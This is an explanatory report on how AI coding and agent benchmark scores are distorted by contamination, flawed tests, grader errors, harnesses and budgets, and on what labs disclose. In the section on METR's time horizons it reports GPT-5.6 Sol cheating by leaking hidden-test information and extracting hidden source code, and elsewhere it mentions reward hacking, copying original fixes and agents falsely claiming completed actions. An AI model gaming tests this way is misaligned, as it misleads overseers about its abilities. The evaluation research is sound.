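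Contamination, a model's exposure to test questions or answers, distorts scores more when the test is unfair. A model can solve a fair task without remembering the answer, but when the tests require something that the task description leaves out, memory may be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter of that name from around Django 4.1. Flawed tests therefore lower everybody's score and also favour models that have seen the answers.

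OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini produced both from a task's identifier alone. The test shows that all three companies' models had been exposed to answers, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected, so it is unclear how much this exposure raised the scores.

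Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the names, layout and wording of the SWE-bench Verified projects so that the code worked as before but looked unfamiliar. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not reduce success on tasks from after the models' release, which suggests that the changes had not simply made the work harder. In a separate experiment, they gave the models each issue piece by piece. Every model showed signs of specific recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or tests.

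The 18% is better evidence of memorized answers than the 65%, which includes cases where a model named only the right file or function. A good programmer can often guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects and up to 53% for other projects.

Memorization seems to matter most on the hardest tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that removing contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Anthropic saw something similar in Mythos Preview. It had a model compare each patch with the original repair, estimate the probability of memorization, and drop suspicious tasks. Mythos Preview kept a wide lead over its predecessor at every setting of this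 filter. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, but wrote that the pattern was consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder tasks. A filter that looks mainly for copied code might also miss a patch that borrows one remembered function name, which is all the Pylint task requires.

Only part of this problem comes from publishing the benchmark. The issues, repairs, tests and release notes were already public on GitHub, and GPT-5.2 appears to have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes. OpenAI could have kept its list of 500 tasks secret, and the answers would still have been in the training data. Publication led to more copies and discussion of them, and developers learned which projects to practise on. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen the tasks.

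### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use *SWE-Bench Pro* instead. This newer benchmark from Scale AI, a data company, has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The tasks require larger code changes, and each comes with a written list of requirements that should make the tests fairer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it made the same switch for its public dashboard.

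In May 2026, Datacurve, a company that was introducing a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, said its audit had found 8% false acceptances and 25% false rejections by SWE-Bench Pro's graders, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge every patch. Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result, and a language model can misjudge a patch. But the finding that SWE-Bench Pro's graders often rejected good work held up.

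OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the total. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures may be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made less than six months earlier.

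A maximum score like the one for SWE-bench Verified is harder to calculate here, because "broken" includes tests that are too lenient, which a model can pass with an incomplete fix. The engineers listed this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. A model that passed those tasks but failed every other broken one would score at most 75 to 77%. The best reported score was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed some tests that OpenAI considered unfair.

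The benchmark's makers then repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Twenty-three engineers spent a combined 404 hours on the tasks that AI auditors had flagged. When an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the original task had to solve it from the new text and pass the hidden tests.

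Before one task was repaired, every model had failed it because the instructions omitted a small detail. The task was to write a program that listed the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name if an application's name was unreadable. Models reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". All five systems in the comparison solved the task once the instructions specified removing the ".app" ending.

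Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the repaired set, which suggests that most of the best models' failures on the old set came from flaws in the benchmark. The score may still partly reflect memory, because all the original fixes are older than the models. The developers also had to block access to GitHub, because a frontier model had copied the original fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

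### What outsiders found

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, which made it useful for finding false rejections but poorly suited to finding false acceptances. The academic paper *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), published eleven months earlier, describes how wrong patches pass because the grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed. In one SymPy task, a patch that stopped a geometry function from crashing could pass even if it didn't raise the error that the original repair raises for certain invalid points.

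In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers generated tests for code that the old tests had missed, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed now failed, or about a fifth. But the first version of the new tests was too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, where it required particular features of the original repair, and the researchers had to revise or delete those tests. Anyone who tightens a grader in private runs the same risk of making it unfair.

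METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches written by AI. The maintainers rejected about a third of the original human fixes. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers' rejection rate for AI patches that passed the tests was roughly half. Some of those rejections were about style, so this is not the tests' false acceptance rate. METR also showed the maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 issues.

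METR's result is weak evidence against OpenAI's, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 18%. Some of METR's patches also came from older models, which fail many fair tasks, so unfair tests account for a smaller share of their failures. OpenAI, by contrast, had selected the tasks on which a stronger model got stuck.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) of Purdue University looked for false rejections across the whole benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and test code and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as unfair only if both models answered no. They tested this procedure on tasks already known to be fair or unfair, many of them from ratings OpenAI published in 2024. It identified 100 of the 112 unfair tasks and wrongly flagged four of the 94 fair ones.

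They then tested the verdicts on patches published by teams that compete on SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best entries included 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, on tasks that both models considered unfair. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the unfair requirements and ran the patches again, and 61% passed. Looser tests will also let some bad patches through. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had objected to, 29% of the failed patches passed. They therefore treat as an upper limit their estimate that each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks and that 28 of the 30 would change places in the ranking.

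The audits give quite different figures for how many tasks are faulty, mainly because they count different things.

| Audit | Benchmark | Faulty tasks | What counts as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 16.4% | A material flaw, among the 138 tasks that o3 often failed |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 23% | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro (public) | 27.4% or 34.1% | Unfair or lenient tests, or a poor description |
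| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro (public) | 35% | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro (public) | 66% | Any repair to the individual task, even to a grading script alone, or its removal |

Aggarwal and Hu also found that the 30 best entries solved an average of 31% of the tasks flagged as flawed, compared with 88% of the rest. Unfair tests therefore make it much harder, but not impossible, for an honest model to pass, so 83.6% is better understood as the score above which a result needs explaining.

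### Why the errors lasted

SWE-bench Verified had been public for eighteen months before a lab, OpenAI, became the first to report the full extent of its false rejections. Some outsiders had examined the benchmark earlier and been reassured, including Epoch AI, a research organization that described its error rate as "relatively low". Publication makes it possible to find errors, but the search still needs funding. OpenAI's audit took more than 800 reviews by experienced engineers and 64 runs of a frontier model on the tasks, which few university groups could afford. Models also had to improve before the errors stood out, because weak models fail for many other reasons.

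Searching for errors has since become much easier. By November 2026, two people at a university could check 1,231 tasks with commercial models and regrade thousands of patches without running any new agents. A published grader is therefore more useful to outsiders now than it was in 2024, and the eighteen-month delay may be a poor guide to how long future errors will last.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of 89 tasks that a model solves by typing commands, shows how outsiders can help with little effort. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions, then checked the 15 lowest-rated tasks by hand. In one, the model was supposed to recover lost changes to a website, but it could pass by copying the finished files from a folder left in view. jonathanpgabor called for a version 2.1 that would only fix the errors.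 Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe such a version in *Benchmarks as Software*. They found defects in 28 tasks. In the new version, scores rose by up to 12 points, though the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed.

An audit is also more useful if its details are public. *One to More, More to One* (2026) screened SWE-Bench Pro for bad tasks before using it, and accepted only cases with published evidence about the individual task. An outsider's public audit supplied 112 cases. OpenAI had judged at least 200 tasks broken, but its audit supplied only one more.

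### Graders that nobody outside can see

At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, even after OpenAI's unusually careful screening. A lab that says experts reviewed its private grader may have checked it less carefully, and readers have no good reason to assume that the grader's error rate is close to zero.

The 16% is not a reliable guide to private tests, however, because the SWE-bench tests came from programmers checking their own repairs, while a lab can write tests specifically for grading, as OpenAI now recommends. The private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are a closer comparison, but the audits by OpenAI, by Dan and colleagues, and by Aggarwal and Hu cover only the 731 public tasks, not the other 1,134. Unless Scale AI prepared those more carefully, a similar share of them is probably faulty, and anyone who cites a score on them is relying on graders that no outsider can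 inspect.

Graders used in training may be worse, since there are thousands of them and they attract less attention. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two AI models to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public collection for training programming models, and judged that 1,091 (48%) had tests that reject correct fixes. A model trained on such tasks gets no reward for some of its correct fixes. Outsiders have no way to find out whether labs' own training tasks are better or worse.

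A lab also has more reason to look for false rejections, which lower its scores, than for false acceptances, which raise them. Its engineers come across false rejections whenever they investigate why their best model failed, but nobody has to explain a success. Labs do sometimes look for false acceptances. OpenAI counted lenient tests in its July audit and has warned that one of its own perfect scores may be inflated. But on SWE-bench Verified, mostly outsiders examined the answers that had passed, and they could do so because the tests and patches were public. If a private grader makes both kinds of error, the false acceptances are likely to last longer.

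## What an outsider needs to repeat a lab's result

An outsider who doubts a score can regrade the model's answers, run the model on the same test again, or write new questions that test the same claim. These checks catch different errors and need different material from the lab. Aggarwal and Hu could regrade thousands of patches because the teams competing on SWE-bench Verified had published them.

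| Check | What the lab has to publish | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading the lab's transcripts | Transcripts and answer keys, plus the grader if the aim is to reproduce the marks exactly | Marking errors |
| Rerunning the same test | Questions, answer keys, grader, harness and settings | Lucky runs and misreported settings |
| Testing the same claim with new questions | A precise description of the method, ideally with an example question | Contamination and unrepresentative questions |

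### Three ways to check a score

Regrading is usually the cheapest check. An outsider who only wants to know whether the marks are right can use a different grader or ask experts, so a lab that considers its grader a trade secret could still let others check its results if it published the transcripts and answer keys.

The transcript may not be enough for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. To regrade that run, an outsider needs a copy of the final database as well as the transcript.

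Transcripts can also show why a model failed. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, includes a test in which models analyse spectra of graphene, a form of carbon. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It produced no results file in 11 of those cases and got the analysis wrong in only two. Someone who saw only the score would probably conclude that the model was bad at analysing spectra.

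To rerun a test, an outsider needs the questions, the grader, the harness and the same model. It can be hard to guarantee that the model is the same, because companies sometimes change the model behind a product name without announcing it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) therefore asks researchers to report the date of each run.

An outsider can test for contamination by writing new questions. Rerunning the original test won't reveal it, because a model that has memorized the answers will succeed again. The lab doesn't have to publish its own questions, but it does have to explain what counts as a correct answer and how hard the questions are, or the new test may measure something else.

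Chance plays a larger part when an outsider uses new questions. Suppose a model can answer half of all possible questions on some subject, and two groups each draw 100 at random. Their scores could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points through luck alone. With 1,000 questions each, they could differ by about 4 points. So an outsider who writes 100 new questions and gets a score ten points below the lab's has not shown that the lab was wrong.

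### Correcting a score for grader errors

If a lab publishes its grader's error rates, readers can correct the score without seeing a single question. Solving the earlier formula for the true score $a$, with $r$ for the rate of false rejection and $w$ for the rate of false acceptance, gives

$$a = \frac{\text{reported score} - w}{1 - r - w}.$$

Take a model whose true score is 40%. A grader with 5% false rejection and 10% false acceptance reports 44.0%, while one with 15% and 2% reports 35.2%. The model's answers are the same, but the scores are almost nine points apart, which is more than the gap between many competing models. A reader who knows the error rates can recover the true score from either report:

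$$\frac{0.440-0.10}{1-0.05-0.10} = 0.40, \qquad \frac{0.352-0.02}{1-0.15-0.02} = 0.40.$$

An outsider needs more than a single rate of agreement with experts, like the 95% in *Beyond Scalars*. In the example, the first grader agrees with a perfect expert on 92.0% of the answers and the second on 92.8%, yet one overstates the score by 4 points and the other understates it by almost 5. Labs that follow STREAM, the checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, state whether they compared a model grader with people. Reporting both error rates would be more useful.

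Readers also need to know how many answers the lab checked. If it found the 10% false acceptance rate by checking 100 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5% to 17.4%. The corrected score could then be from about 34% to 43%, even if the false rejection rate is known exactly. The checked answers should also come from the model whose score is being corrected, since Huang and colleagues found that rule-based graders falsely reject more answers from stronger models.

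In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, introduced a statistical method for assessing how reliable a model grader is. According to AISI's *Science of Evaluations*, the method can do this while answering the study's main question. A lab that uses such a method would have the grader's error rates when it writes its system card.

### Deciding which successes count

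The formula assumes that grading errors are spread evenly over a test. That can be badly misleading when a model cheats, because a few disputed successes on the hardest tasks may have a large effect on the result, as with METR's estimates of time horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR uses over a hundred software tasks and times human experts on most of them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. In the example from OpenAI's playbook, disqualifying reward-hacked successes roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4.

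The effect was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, one for each way of treating such attempts.

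| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

One decision about grading therefore changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the disputed attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

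Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them and decide whether to change the marks. If a lab published only the automatic code for a test like this, it would leave out this review, which moved Sol's estimate from over 270 hours to 11. To repeat the result, an outsider would need the written rule for what counts as cheating and the list of disqualified runs, and preferably their transcripts.

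METR publishes its analysis code and raw data but keeps some of its tasks private, so outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis but not the whole test. Repeating the analysis is still useful because mistakes also occur after grading. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its estimates.

### Budgets and harnesses

Even with a perfect grader, the same model can score very differently if the test's limits change. Most tests cap the number of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) that a model can read and write per attempt. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, where raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher cap.

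AISI found a similar pattern in tests it ran alongside Irregular, a security company. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. An old default limit may therefore hide some of the progress between two generations of models.

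AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the trend were steady, that model would gain a little over five points per doubling and score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens. Three careful labs using these budgets could report 5%, 17.5% and 30% for the same model with the same grader. If each lab's safety policy required stricter safeguards at 20%, only the lab that used 50 million tokens would apply them.

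This pattern may not hold for every test, since AISI notes that METR's results point to smaller gains from large budgets on some software tasks. An outsider cannot tell whether a score comes from a test where a larger budget helps a lot or only a little unless the lab reports the limit it set and whether performance had levelled off. AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and says only some do.

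The harness matters about as much. The Hugging Face guide cites a study of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected version of the public command-line benchmark. As PyTorchKR reports, an OpenAI model's accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points when the researchers moved it from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus-2. The gap narrowed when they allowed more time per task, so they attributed it more to the time limit than to the model's ability. Someone who reran the test with the right grader but a different harness might have accused OpenAI of inflating its score.

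How a harness handles long tasks may be part of the explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier work so the model can keep track of it. The company argues that the right harness depends on the claim. A tester should use the best harness available when estimating the most a model can do, but should normally give two models the same harness and budget when comparing them.

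Readers often can't tell from a release announcement which of these claims a score supports. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that, judged by the published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best at programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts this conclusion and complains that the companies published very little about the harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling used to produce the scores.

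### How much testers disclose

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many labs, publishes more about its grading than the labs usually do. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page gives the number of questions, number of repeats, scoring method and weight for each of the nine tests in its main index. The page also has sections for the prompts given to model graders, the patterns used to extract answers, and the history of changes to the method. An outsider can check the extraction patterns for mistakes like matching the "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT", as in the trivia experiment.

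Even so, nobody outside the company could rerun the whole index, because five of its nine tests, which account for 60% of the weight, are private. Artificial Analysis now lists the tests named in the section on prompts, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, as "legacy", though the prompt for Humanity's Last Exam may also work for its successor, HLE-Diamond, which is in the index. The company's practice is a useful model for describing a method, but it helps outsiders more with old scores than with current ones.

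The papers that introduce benchmarks often leave gaps too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports of the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon on the discrepancy but could not decide which report to cite. The scores came from different harnesses, and the maintainers of the official harness had changed its version label in the meantime.

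The audit covers twelve well-known papers, eight on benchmarks for agents and four on older benchmarks that ask for a single answer. One person gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five points:

- the exact version of the benchmark and grader
- the harness
- the model's settings
- the cost
- a count of the different kinds of failure

The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Full identification would have required a digest, a kind of fingerprint that changes whenever any part of the software changes.

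Moghadasi and Ghaderi attribute part of the gap to the harness, which they did not score for the older benchmarks, but their figures don't support this. Without the harness item, the agent papers' average falls slightly, to 0.36. Cost accounts for more of the difference, since the agent papers averaged 0 on it and the older ones 0.5.

The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20. It lost marks for not describing a harness, the cost of running the models, or how often each kind of failure occurred. Outsiders could use what was public to find hundreds of unfair tests in SWE-bench, but they would have had trouble repeating the paper's results.

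The audit is a pilot, and its averages are rough. A second rater might have scored several items differently, and for two of the papers the rater had only the abstract and the public code repository to work from. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so the system-card reviews by Reed and colleagues are stronger evidence about how labs report their own scores.

Researchers also find gaps when they try to fill in a standard form from a developer's documents. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports, designed a short form to fix those problems, and tried it on three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the completed form has no metric for six of the eleven benchmark scores. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat a score like 84.8 on a mathematics test if they don't know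 exactly what the developer counted.

### Shared records

One remedy is to store everybody's results in a common format. EvalEval, the research coalition that produced *Evaluation Cards*, keeps such a database on Hugging Face. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says the database holds more than 22,000 model results on 2,200 benchmarks, translated from 31 formats. IBM counts over two dozen evaluation harnesses in use and says that scores on nominally the same test can differ by up to 20 points.

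AISI has joined this effort, and *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, September 2026) describes its joint work with EvalEval. Their cooperation makes sense because AISI, a government institute, runs many tests on new models, and EvalEval has a place to record the settings. But a shared database can hold only the settings that testers enter, and *Evaluation Cards* found that almost all existing records lacked at least one basic setting.

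Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore suggest that the harness should write the record itself. They published patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses save a small file at the end of each run. The file lists the versions of the benchmark, grader and harness, along with the settings, the cost and the number of failures of each kind. It can hold a fingerprint of the system prompt instead of the full text, so an outsider who gets the prompt elsewhere can check that it matches.

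Labs could do the same with a private grader. The fingerprint would show whether the grader had changed, though not whether it was accurate. If a lab changed its grader between two system cards without mentioning it, readers would know not to compare the two scores.

### When the grader is public and the model is not

Simula's criticism of Anthropic's card suggests that, even with a published grader, outsiders cannot repeat a result unless they also have the model, the harness and the computing budget.

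Money may be the smallest of these obstacles for an ordinary benchmark. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, the around 1,000 runs METR needs to estimate one model's time horizon would cost about $10,000, which many university groups could afford. Tests that run for days or use many agents at once can cost far more.

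Access to the model is harder to replace. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, neither of which OpenAI offers to ordinary customers. Customers who run the same dangerous-capability test on the public version may get refusals, which would lower the score, or miss cheating that is visible only in the reasoning, which would raise it. A different score would therefore be weak evidence about whether the original was right.

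Labs also stop offering old models, and outsiders then cannot rerun the test or try new questions on those models, even if the full grader is public. Outsiders can still regrade the original answers if the lab has published the transcripts.

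## Whether users check answers better when they know how labs do

Researchers can use a published procedure to correct a lab's score. Publication might also help people who never look at the score but rely on the answers. Suppose a lab reveals that the grader for its legal test ignores citations. A lawyer who learns this starts looking up every case the model cites, and fewer invented cases end up in court filings. This requires that the lab publish the relevant detail, that the lawyer or the firm that built the lawyer's software come across it, that one of them change what they check, and that the new checks catch errors the old ones missed.

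### What a scoring rule tells a user

A lab can state its scoring rule in one sentence without revealing any questions, and readers can tell from that rule whether the test rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

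Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, propose a different rule. The tester chooses a confidence threshold $t$ and takes off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

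The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets eight right. The second model wins 68 to 60 under the usual rule, which counts only correct answers, but loses −28 to 60 under the stricter one, which also subtracts three points for each wrong answer.

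Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make things up because developers want high scores and most tests penalize a model for admitting that it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing certainly raises expected scores under that rule, but this doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from scoring rules. They also attribute some errors to an earlier stage, when a model first learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

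Users can still learn to give little weight to a confident tone. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people hear unhedged statements as confident, and human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge, directly measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

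The rates vary widely by model. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's next two models.

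Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is 12 of the 21 it did not get right, a guess rate of roughly 57%. The same calculation works for other models, though all the results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

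| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 57% | 12 | 13% |

Fable's guess rate is at least as high as Opus's, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly. The last column is more useful than the guess rate for deciding how carefully to check an answer.

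Even that column may not apply to the product a person uses. Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate is 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at medium. Artificial Analysis also runs this test without tools, so a chatbot that searches the web may do better.

### Who reads system cards

Most users will never see such figures unless someone shows them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. Mitchell and colleagues had intended model cards to be a page or two long, but the system cards in this collection averaged about 30,700 words, or around two hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

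Length is only indirect evidence about readers, and direct evidence is scarce. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. In an experiment, the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that some developers notice documentation when they choose a model. But people can download a model without reading how anyone tested it, and chatbot users don't download models.

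One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought that model cards looked like summaries of academic papers. Another observed that some people read all the documentation, while others turn to it only when they run into a problem. If that is typical, people will mostly look up how a lab grades answers after they have had a problem with a model, so a short passage that is easy to find would serve them better than a thorough one deep in a long document.

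Users may also learn about a card from someone who has read it. Campsie and colleagues mention the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes analyses of individual cards, often book-length. They also tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. A lab's description of its grader could reach many people this way if summarizers think it worth including.

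### What changes people's reliance on AI

Many experiments have tested what makes people accept or question an AI's answer. The closest to publishing a grading procedure are those that tell people how accurate a system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people can rely on a system more when they are told its accuracy or given an explanation of its answer, and less when it expresses uncertainty. Greater reliance does no harm when the answer is right, so the better experiments measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

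*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations and sources affect whether people accept a model's answers, using a large controlled experiment with a preregistered analysis. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers, some of which contained known errors. They used the full reference document, passages a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and did so faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes, especially on long answers.

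These results favour evidence people can inspect over a verdict they have to take on trust. But a source helps only if people inspect it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded whether people checked an AI's answers elsewhere, by clicking links or searching the web. The experiment showed a large group of participants the model's uncertainty about single words or word fragments, about the relationships stated in the answer, or about the answer as a whole. The word-by-word display made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot its errors. The relationship display was meant to encourage caution, but it made people check less, apparently because they treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for looking things up.

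Other experiments have had different results. *PaperTrail* cites one in which showing uncertainty word by word reduced excessive reliance on the AI, though people took longer and did not reliably get better at judging when to rely on it. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could also be effective. So the effect seems to depend on the task and the design of the display, and is unlikely to be predictable from first principles.

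None of these experiments told people how a lab grades its models, and no published study seems to have done so. The claim that this disclosure makes users check answers better is therefore untested. Labs could test it fairly cheaply by giving two groups the same answers with known errors, showing only one group the grading procedure, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepts. Chat logs would be a poor substitute because they show what a user typed next but usually not what the user looked up elsewhere.

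### Firms that can run the grader themselves

Companies that build products on a model, and institutions that buy one for their staff, can make much better use of what labs publish than ordinary users can. They can assign somebody to read the documentation. They can also run a published grader on their own cases, and they learn more from that than from the lab's score.

Labs already encourage developers to write their own tests. Anthropic advises them to match the tests to their own mix of tasks and include awkward cases, such as sarcasm or questions full of typos. Its sample code grades how well a model labels the mood of tweets, and a shop could replace the tweets with customer messages and change little else.

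In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. One of its examples is Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos. Descript first graded results by hand and later moved to model graders, with criteria from its product team and periodic human checks. Anthropic claims companies with such tests can adopt a new model in days, while competitors without them need weeks. This is a vendor's advice, supported by customers' stories and not by a controlled comparison.

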